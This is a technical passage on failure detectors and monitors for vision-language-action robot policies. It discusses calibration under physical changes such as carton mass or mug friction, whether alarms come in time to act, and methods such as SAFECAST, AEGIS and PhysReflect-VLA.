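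### When the physics changes after calibration

The guarantee can fail when the physics changes, leading to either false alarms or missed detections. Suppose engineers calibrate the wrist-force monitor on empty milk cartons and get a threshold of 0.6 N. If the robot then handles full cartons with a grip strong enough to hold them, every successful lift produces a residual of 2.7 N and a false alarm. If the engineers instead calibrate on a mixture of full and empty cartons without changing the expected mass, the threshold rises to at least 2.7 N. The monitor then raises no alarm when a full carton appears where the policy needs an empty one.

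Before the lift, a detector that uses only camera images gives a full carton the same score as an empty one, because closed cartons look alike. Its false-alarm rate stays at the target level while the policy fails more often.

One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data for the detector from *SAFE*. They reran the policy under each change, so the new data included its actual responses. Results improved in simulation and on a real arm.

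Some of the improved scores are still poor. Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of failures caught. For π₀ on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. For π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from flagging every run.

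The same method could include heavier cartons or wet mugs, but it would cover only the changes somebody thought to add. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

### Tests that change appearance

The table lists the main differences between the runs used to prepare each detector and those used to test it. PFD is Lee and Har's perturbation method.

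| Detector | What the tests changed |
|---|---|
| SAFE | Tasks, with their objects and instructions |
| FIPER | Size, shape and position of objects, twist of a rope |
| ActProbe | Tasks, policies and, in the real trials, the robot |
| PFD | Positions, scenes, and the colour, texture or size of objects |
| SAFECAST | Clutter, lighting, objects, starting positions and wording |

None of these tests varied mass, friction or stability separately from appearance. The rope test came closest to a purely mechanical change. Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis before the robot folded it into a pretzel shape, which changed how it bent, but they also varied its starting arrangement and reported one result for both changes. Larger blocks in their other tasks may also have been heavier, and unfamiliar objects in any of the tests may have differed in weight or surface, but the results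 don't separate these effects.

The reported accuracies are therefore weak evidence about hidden physical errors, and there is reason to expect lower accuracy on those errors. Most of the policies in Xu's experiment commanded the same lift for a full carton as for a light one. A detector that uses only the commands would have received nearly the same input in both cases, at least until the extra weight changed the arm's motion and the policy responded. Detectors based on internal activations might do better, because many policies also receive joint positions, which change slightly when the arm sags. Running these detectors on Xu's light and full cartons, with the instruction held fixed, would be a simple test.

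### Whether the warning leaves time to act

An object dropped from a height h takes √(2h/g) to land, or about a quarter of a second for 30 cm. An alarm can count as early in the usual statistics even if it comes far too late to respond to such a fall.

Suppose a run may last up to 20 seconds, and a mug slips from the gripper after 5 seconds at a height of 30 cm, hitting the floor at 5.25 seconds. If the alarm comes at 6 seconds, the detection time is 30% of the maximum run time, the same as FIPER's average. The run also counts as a correctly predicted failure, because the statistics compare the alarm with the run's final label, not with the moment the mug could no longer be saved.

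Detectors based on the policy's outputs can't react between two action chunks. In Lee and Har's simulated tests, the robot executed all 10 steps of each chunk, which takes half a second at 20 commands a second. The detector also averages its score over the last five chunks, so a sudden slip at first affects only the newest of the five values. On average, its alarms came 56% of the way through a run. Averaging reduces false alarms and suits failures that develop slowly, such as repeated missed grasps, but it is poorly suited to sudden failures, such as a falling mug.

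Some alarms come before the failure. In one of Lee and Har's examples, a plate had moved, and the policy put a bowl where the plate used to be. The score crossed the threshold before the robot had put the bowl down. But in the real failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. A late alarm only loses time if the arm has frozen, but if the robot has dropped a glass, the alarm is too late to prevent the damage, though it may help a person clean up.

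The time available to respond to a wrong assumption depends mostly on where in the task the error appears. A carton that is still on the table, or 1 cm above it, can go back down without damage, but a carton past the table's edge can't. A robot could therefore pause about a centimetre up and compare the measured force with the expected one before moving on. The pause takes perhaps half a second, and if the forces don't match, the robot can still put the carton down safely.

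Squeezing offers such a pause only if the gripper closes slowly. If the grip force on an egg rises by 50 N per second, it takes a tenth of a second to pass 5 N, which cracks the shell. At 5 N per second, it takes a second, long enough for a monitor to stop the fingers once the force exceeds the roughly half a newton needed to hold the egg.

A timely alarm also needs a good response. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested a system in simulation that switched control from a small policy to a larger one when a probe of the small policy's activations predicted failure. The small policy alone failed in 646 of 700 runs, and the handover rescued 10.1% of those. Handing over the same share of steps at random rescued 5.1%, so the timing of the alarms helped. But about nine in ten of the failures were not rescued, even though the probe had a ROC-AUC of 76% from the first 30% of the run.

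An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. Chen cites a result from language models in which interventions triggered by a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 94% lowered task success by 26 percentage points for this reason. If one alarm in six is justified, as in the mug example, pausing briefly is sensible, but abandoning the task usually isn't.

### Checking an action before and after it

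*PhysReflect-VLA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds the response into the control loop. It works with an existing VLA and adds a check before and after each action.

Before the robot moves, the VLA proposes several short sequences of actions. A forward model predicts the state that each action would lead to, and an inverse model then works backwards from the predicted change to the action that would explain it. The system adds up the squared differences

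E = Σ ‖a − â‖²

where a is a proposed action and â is the reconstructed one. It executes the sequence with the lowest total, or asks for new proposals if every total is too high.

After the action, the system compares the observed state with the predicted one. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, a third network produces short advice, such as to reduce the contact force or approach from another direction. The system appends the advice to the instruction, and the VLA proposes new actions. To train this network, the researchers collected failures, had a vision-language model write advice for each, and then searched for actions that corrected the problem.

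They tested the system on five real tasks, including opening a drawer, pushing an object into a slot and pressing two parts together, with 100 runs per task. The average success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.6% with OpenVLA and from 82.0% to 85.0% with a stronger version of it. If the runs were independent, the first gain is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and chance could easily produce the second. With OpenVLA, the average was 77.0% without the advice and 75.6% without the check before acting.

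The check before acting measures whether two learned models agree, not whether the action is physically possible. If both models learned from light cartons, the forward model predicts that a full carton will rise, and the inverse model correctly recovers the lifting command from that prediction. The total is then low, so the robot tries to lift a carton it may not be able to hold.

The comparison after the action can catch this error because the carton doesn't rise as predicted. This mismatch is a residual, like the one in wrist force, but it comes from an overhead camera. Yang and colleagues describe no force measurement, so a problem has to become visible before the system can respond to it. They also didn't vary mass or friction, so their results are better evidence of the system's general reliability than of its ability to correct a particular physical assumption.

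### From an alarm to a diagnosis

The detectors discussed here output a single score for the whole situation. When the score crosses the threshold, something is probably wrong, but the score doesn't show whether the cause is a heavy object, a slippery one, a blocked path or a misread instruction.

Forces can sometimes separate these causes. Suppose a policy squeezes a mug with 4 N per finger and expects it to weigh 2.9 N. The mug stays on the table while the fingers slide up its sides. If it is wet, with a coefficient of friction of 0.25, the fingers can pull up with at most 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2 N, so the wrist carries 0.9 N less than expected. If it is dry but weighs 500 g, the fingers can pull with up to 4 N, and the wrist carries 1.1 N more than expected. A camera shows much the same scene in both cases, but the sign of the residual tells them apart. (Both forces are slightly lower once the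 fingers slide.)

In other cases the force is ambiguous, but a camera image can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a robot slowly pushes a 300 g box, 6 cm wide, at a point 15 cm above the table. It assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 and expects the box to slide at 0.88 N, but the box starts to move at 0.59 N. Either the coefficient is just under 0.2 and the box is sliding, or the coefficient is 0.3 and the box is starting to tip. The robot can keep pushing if the box is sliding, but it has to stop and push lower down if the box is tipping. An image can distinguish the two cases by showing whether the box is tilting.

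Some responses are safe even when the robot doesn't know which assumption failed. Stopping, putting the object down or calling a person usually works whether the mug is wet or heavy, as long as the alarm comes while the mug is still close to the table. Other responses can make things worse if the robot is wrong about the cause. For example, squeezing harder saves a slipping mug but crushes an egg. Handing control to a stronger policy doesn't help if that policy was trained on the same dry mugs.

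The advice in *PhysReflect-VLA* implies a cause for each failure. For example, a suggestion to reduce the contact force implies that the robot pressed too hard. Yang and colleagues measured whether tasks succeeded more often, not whether the advice named the right cause. An experimenter could test this by making one known change, such as adding a hidden weight or a strip of slippery tape, and counting how often the advice matched it. A robot that identifies the cause correctly can also use it to adjust its next attempt, while a robot that only stops will grip the same mug the same way again.
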